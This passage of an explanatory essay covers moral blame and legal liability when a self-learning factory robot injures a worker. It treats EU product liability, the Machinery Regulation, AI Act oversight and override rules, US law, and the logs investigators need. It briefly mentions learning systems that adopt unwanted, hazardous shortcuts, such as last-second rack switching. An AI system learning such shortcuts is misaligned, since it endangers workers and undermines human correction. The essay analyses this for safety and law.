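Prosecutors charged Vasquez even though the press called the car she was monitoring autonomous, partly because they couldn't charge the car and partly because she had made a mistake of her own. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. If only one of them made an error, people mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. This isn't a direct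 replication of the workplace experiment, because it concerned cars and asked a somewhat different question. But it suggests that calling a machine autonomous may do little to protect a supervisor who has also made a mistake.

These experiments can show how people assign blame and which details change their minds. This helps predict how colleagues, managers or jurors might react to an accident. A maker that calls its robot autonomous in an accident report may shift blame away from the people who built and ran it, so readers have reason to be suspicious of the word. Douglas Gillan, one of the researchers, was also concerned that employers may find it harder to hold employees accountable when people can blame the robot.

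The experiments can't show who deserves the blame, because most people could be wrong about it, just as most people could misjudge how long it takes to stop a car. They might blame an autonomous robot even if robots can't be guilty of anything, or blame a supervisor who had no time to act.

The participants may still have been responding to something relevant, since a person who reads "autonomous" may reasonably infer that the human had less control, which is a good reason for less blame. Researchers could test this by varying the label separately from the facts. They could describe the same robot as "autonomous" to some people and "supervised" to others, and give the human ten seconds and an alarm to override the robot in half of the stories, and one second without an alarm in the rest. If blame depended on the time and the alarm, people would be using roughly the right conditions. An investigator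 would have good reason to leave the label out of the accident report if blame depended on the label instead.

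## Who is legally liable and what records must be kept

Legal liability can differ from moral blame, so even a careless supervisor may owe no damages. The case of the arm that burned a worker's hand with a hot casting shows how this can happen once we consider the companies involved.

Suppose the factory is in the European Union and lets a worker clean one cooling rack while the arm fills the other, so the cell is a collaborative application in the sense of ISO 10218:2025. One company made the arm, and another supplied the software that chooses the rack and keeps learning after installation. An integrator combined the two with a gripper, a screen and the sensor that only sounds an alarm, and delivered the cell in March 2027. The worker's employer runs the cell and also employs the supervisor, who can redirect a casting. In autumn 2027, the arm drops a casting on the worker's hand.

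### Which European rules apply, and when

The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), governs the worker's claim against the companies that supplied the cell. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets the safety requirements for the cell. The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed those rules and changed how they apply to machines.

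| Start date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| After 8 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products first marketed or put into service after that day |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, replacing a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as some uses in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
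| By 2 August 2028 | Matching AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation |

The new directive originally covered products marketed after 9 December 2026, and the old one covered those marketed before that date, so neither covered a robot first sold on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by making the new directive apply from 9 December. Member states have until that day to write the directive into national law, so a claimant should check that the country concerned has done so.

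The date the product reached the market, not the date of the injury, determines which rules apply. If the robot maker had sold the arm in November 2026, the worker's claim against that company would fall under the old rules and the claim against the integrator under the new ones.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

A bare arm can't perform a specific job, so it fits the Machinery Regulation's definition of "partly completed machinery". Its maker must supply assembly instructions and a declaration that the arm meets the relevant requirements. The company that gives the arm a specific job, called the integrator, is the manufacturer of the finished machine. It must assess the risks, sign the declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Signing the declaration makes the integrator responsible for compliance. A factory that builds a cell for its own use has the same duties.

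An employer can also become the manufacturer later by making a "substantial modification", physical or digital, that the original manufacturer didn't plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and it must require either new protective measures that involve altering the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Replacing a foam gripper with a blade would probably qualify if the cell then needed a scanner wired into its safety controller, but might not if a plain fence were enough.

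The risk assessment for a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must include hazards the manufacturer can foresee from how the machine is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must also prevent the machine from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while it learns.

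That last requirement covers the learned rack-switching that looked like a responsibility gap. The law required the integrator to design a cell that couldn't adopt such a rule if it was dangerous.

If a self-evolving system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer can't certify it without an outside assessment body. A learned model that detects people and stops the arm would need this assessment, but one that only chooses racks would not. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to keep the stop function out of the learned software, which is also the safer design.

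The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model that stopped learning before sale counts as self-evolving. Industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the outside assessments until at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide settles the question. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay.

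Some of the requirements concern the person supervising the machine. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and where relevant a self-evolving machine must communicate what it is going to do and why. Designers must also avoid monitoring tasks that demand lengthy concentration, so an integrator who expects someone to watch a screen all day for unexpected arm movements will struggle to comply.

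### A legal supervisor who can do little more than stop the machine

The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of "supervisor" for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift. The supervisor monitors the machine remotely but not continuously. The machine must send the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and alerts about dangers that need intervention. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

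However, the function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do these things only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or by camera, and when its protective devices are working. The machine must still carry out its safety functions by itself.

So the law permits slightly more than a stop, but much less than the override sense of "cobot" requires. A supervisor could send a forklift to a safe bay but couldn't use this function to give it a new task. The limit makes sense for safety, because a remote person with a partial view could steer the machine into someone. How the limit applies to fleet software, which dispatchers use to change tasks all day, is less clear. A manufacturer could argue that assigning work is separate from supervising, but it should settle this with its assessor before the software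 ships.

These rules don't cover driverless taxis, because the regulation excludes motor vehicles. It also excludes many household appliances, and it is debatable whether a home humanoid counts as one.

### Article 14 and what happened to it

The AI Act comes closer than any other European law to the override sense of "cobot". *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output. They must also be able to intervene or stop the system in a safe state, for example with a stop button.

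The Act therefore treats overriding and stopping as different powers. In the casting cell, the output is "rack B", and the supervisor overrides it by choosing rack A. The supervisor can reverse the output only until the arm lets go. Article 14 doesn't set a time limit, so anyone challenging a button that works one second too late has to rely on the word "effectively". The article does require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias.

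But Article 14 won't apply directly to the casting cell. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, but nearly all of them apply to products under Section B only if the product law itself includes them. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and related provisions, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

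Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all the regulated product sectors because it said existing laws already covered them. Germany pushed for the exemption, but most member states resisted, and machinery was the only one of the twelve sectors exempted. AI in a medical device, such as a surgical robot, stays directly under Article 14 if it is high-risk.

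EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. That is a fair reading, but some protection could be lost. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the Commission doesn't have to carry this article over. A manufacturer may therefore have to build an override, while the duty to assign a capable person to operate it comes only from general workplace safety law.

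The high-risk rules may not cover the rack-choosing software. AI inside a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. The amendment's explanatory text says that software intended solely to optimise performance doesn't serve a safety function. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, as a law firm's summary on Mondaq notes, so a lawyer could argue that rack selection qualifies. Even so, the cell probably wouldn't need the outside assessment without a learned safety function. In that case, the rules wouldn't require an override for rack selection, the decision that led to the worker's burn, even after August 2028.

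### Who pays for the burned hand in Europe

Under the Product Liability Directive, the worker has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The integrator is the easiest party to hold liable, because it didn't connect the sensor to the arm. It can't reduce what it owes the worker by blaming the supervisor, because under the directive a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If national law allows, the integrator may try to recover some of the money from others afterwards.

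The software supplier may be liable too. The directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions, for instance if the integrator never gave the software data on which rack was occupied. If both companies are liable, the worker can claim the full amount from either. The integrator can then pursue the supplier, unless the supplier was a small firm and the integrator had waived that right by contract.

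The robot maker will probably pay nothing if the arm moved exactly as instructed. The maker might have to pay if the arm's brakes failed or the arm did not respond to a command to change racks.

The directive doesn't make the employer liable merely for using the cell. What the employer owes depends on the country's law. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance pays the worker, who can generally sue the employer or a colleague only for deliberate harm. Under such a rule, the worker generally couldn't sue the supervisor who finished a text message while the alarm sounded, but the employer could still discipline the supervisor and a prosecutor could bring charges, as one did against the driver in the Uber crash. An employer's position is less certain if it built the cell itself, because the directive treats those who make products for their own use as manufacturers.

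#### A manufacturer that can still change the software

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and the ability to send updates counts as control. So if the integrator can update the software over the internet, it can't use this defence for a fault the software learned in June, three months after delivery.

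The company could give up remote access to limit its liability, but this wouldn't fully protect it. A court judging whether the product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning, and a cell that could learn something dangerous may have been defective when it was sold.

#### Easier proof

An injured worker can't easily show what went wrong inside a learned model. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that the defect, the link or both are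 likely.

The safety rules therefore matter in a compensation claim. If the worker shows that the cell learned a hazardous rule, in breach of the Machinery Regulation, the court presumes a defect and the integrator has to disprove it. The duty to communicate planned actions would help the worker less, because it appears among requirements about fatigue and stress, and the integrator could argue that its purpose isn't to prevent burns.

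### The same injury in the United States

An injured American worker would normally start with workers' compensation, which pays for medical care and part of lost wages regardless of fault. In return, the worker generally can't sue the employer for negligence, and in most states can't sue a co-worker either. The exceptions are mostly for deliberate harm. Texas, unusually, lets private employers opt out of the system, but those that do can be sued for negligence.

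Workers' compensation benefits depend little on whether the supervisor had ten seconds or one to intervene. They don't cover pain and suffering, so a badly injured worker has a strong reason to look for another company to sue.

That company is usually a manufacturer or integrator, and state law governs the claim. The worker may argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that this machine was badly made, or that the warnings were inadequate. For a design claim, many states expect evidence of a safer alternative. Here the integrator had an obvious one, which was to connect the sensor to the arm. The maker of a non-defective component is generally not liable when someone else builds a bad design around it, which would help the robot maker. Courts have not settled when software sold separately counts as a product, but they can more easily treat software inside a robot as part of one.

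In 1979, Robert Williams had climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Michigan when a one-ton automated vehicle struck and killed him. The machine kept working for half an hour after his death. His family sued the manufacturer, Litton Industries, for negligent design and failure to warn of the danger, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

The jury could reach that result without a theory of robot autonomy, by asking whether the manufacturer should have expected people in the racks and protected them. The case supports the view that ordinary product law can handle a robot nobody stopped in time. But a jury's verdict doesn't bind later courts, and because this machine followed instructions that people had written, the case is weaker evidence about a robot that learned its fatal behaviour after delivery.

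OSHA inspects employers and can fine them, but it doesn't compensate anyone. It has no standard for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting off their energy during servicing, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. A published robot standard can help show that the industry recognised a hazard. OSHA could therefore fine the employer for letting someone clean beside an active rack, even though the worker couldn't sue the employer for the same decision.

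### When an override changes who pays

| What happened | European product liability | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor had ten seconds and did nothing | A manufacturer of a defective cell still owes the worker the full amount | Workers' compensation stays the same; in some states a jury can assign part of the fault to the employer, which reduces the manufacturer's share |
| The injured worker held the override and carelessly failed to use it | A court may reduce or refuse compensation | Workers' compensation usually stays the same; an award against the manufacturer may shrink |
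| The override could not work in time | The manufacturer gains little by pointing to the button, which may help to show a defect | The same facts support a claim of defective design |
| The employer disconnected the override | The manufacturer can argue that the defect arose after sale | The manufacturer can argue that the alteration caused the injury |
| The casting hit a visitor | The manufacturer's position is the same; national law decides whether the employer pays for the supervisor's negligence | The visitor can sue the employer for the supervisor's negligence |

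An override matters least to liability when an insured employee is hurt while someone else controls the override, and far more when a visitor is hurt, because the case against the employer may then depend on whether the supervisor had a fair chance to act.

The second row creates an awkward incentive for manufacturers to give the override to the person most likely to get hurt, because doing so gives them a better chance of reducing what they owe. There are also good safety reasons to put a stop button within that person's reach, so a court should check whether the person could have used it. For example, a worker with one hand in the rack and one second of warning wasn't at fault for failing to press the button.

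### Does autonomy defeat existing law?

People who think existing law is enough can point out that strict product liability never depended on predicting the exact accident. A manufacturer pays for an exploding bottle even though nobody knew which bottle would explode. The new European directive extends this approach to software, learning and updates, and insurance pays injured workers regardless of who controlled the machine. On this view, an autonomous robot is another product, and a manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the robot made the decision.

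The opposing view is strongest where the law requires a fault or a defect. If a robot injures someone while performing as safely as anyone could expect, there may be no defect to claim for. The directive also exempts a manufacturer from liability if, throughout the time it controlled the product, scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough to discover the defect. A company could argue that nobody could have discovered what its model would learn. Member states may remove this defence, in some cases only for particular products, so a victim injured by the same robot could be compensated in one country but not in another.

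That defence is narrower than it sounds because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company's engineers expected. Developers know that learning systems find unwanted shortcuts, so it would be hard to argue that no test could have revealed last-second rack switching. The defence would be stronger for a new kind of failure.

National law still governs negligence claims, such as those by a visitor who sues the employer or a business whose equipment the robot destroys. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI caused the harm, but abandoned it in 2025. The business can't claim under the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

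Existing law therefore looks adequate for the burned worker, who has insurance and a strong claim against the integrator. The robot's autonomy doesn't defeat that claim in principle, but it makes the facts much harder to establish. If nobody recorded which rack the software chose, or when, the lawyers will argue about what probably happened.

### The logs that the law requires

The Machinery Regulation sets two logging requirements. The first covers data about any "intervention" and new versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and this log must remain available for five years after the upload. The second applies to self-evolving machines, whose software-based safety systems must be able to record data about safety-related decisions. This data must be kept for one year.

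"Intervention" here probably means legitimate or illegitimate interference with hardware and software, as it does elsewhere in the regulation, rather than a supervisor's override. A log could therefore satisfy the rule by recording that a technician changed the safety settings in May, even if it did not record that a supervisor pressed a button in October.

The one-year log is also incomplete. It covers safety systems, so it may record that the sensor detected a person but not which rack the software chose. One year is also shorter than the time the worker has to sue, which is three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and normally no more than ten years from when the product reached the market. If they sue after 18 months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the data, and a court can order it to disclose only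 evidence it still has.

Both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority requests it and gives reasons. But the Product Liability Directive lets courts order the disclosure of relevant evidence. A court may need to decide whether a worker could obtain these logs for a compensation claim.

Manufacturers have also resisted the five-year duty. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine-tool industry, asked for a delay because the requirement was unclear and the relevant standards weren't due until late 2026. ETUC opposed this delay too. The consolidated text of May 2026 still contained the duty and the January 2027 start date.

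The AI Act's broader logging rules require high-risk systems to record events automatically and providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The Commission must reflect these rules in the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, but only for high-risk AI.

In the United States, employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. They must also keep injury records for five years. These records describe the injury but rarely explain why the robot acted as it did. No general federal rule requires a factory robot to log overrides, but a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve any relevant evidence it already has.

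### The records an investigator needs

The legal minimum won't reliably explain the burned hand, so the factory has to decide before any accident what else to record.

| Question | What to secure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who held authority? | Shift roster, logins, training records, and the written rule on who may redirect a casting | The login may belong to someone who had gone home |
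| What did the robot decide? | Software version, sensor readings, the chosen rack, the time of each change, and what the screen displayed | An explanation that the software generates afterwards may not match how it reached the decision |
| When did the supervisor send the override? | Alarm log and the button's own record | The control panel and the arm may keep different time |
| When did it take effect? | Joint positions and independent video | "Command accepted" appears before the arm changes direction |

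A difference between clocks can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the logs from the ten-second version of the accident contain these entries, measured in seconds after the software chose rack B:

| Time | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Alarm sounds | Arm controller |
| 9.1 | Supervisor presses the button | Control panel |
| 9.3 | Controller accepts the command | Arm controller |
| 10.0 | Arm releases the casting | Arm controller |
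| 10.2 | Arm begins to turn towards rack A | Arm controller |

The supervisor appears to have waited nine seconds. The override needed 1.1 seconds to take effect, so pressing it before 8.9 seconds would have saved the worker's hand.

If the investigator finds that the panel's clock was two seconds ahead of the controller's, then the supervisor actually pressed the button at 7.1 seconds, and the command spent 2.2 seconds on the network. With the usual delay of 0.2 seconds, the arm would have turned at 8.2 seconds, well before the release. In that case, the supervisor was slow but in time, and the main failure was in the network that the integrator or the employer had set up.

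An investigator should compare the clocks before anyone restarts the equipment, since a restart may synchronise them and erase the difference. The investigator should also copy the logs immediately and block software updates. If the software keeps learning, the investigator needs a copy of the model as it was at the time of the accident, because the robot may behave differently when tested a week later.

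A factory can delete routine logs soon after recording them if it preserves all records from around the time of an accident or near miss. Keeping those records for ten years would match the normal outer limit for European product claims. The logs also show how quickly named employees react, so in Europe the logs are subject to data protection law. If managers use them to rank supervisors, supervisors may press the button to protect their scores, or may avoid shifts with difficult robots.

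The factory should also log successful overrides, so that it can tell whether a failure was one in three attempts or one in three thousand.
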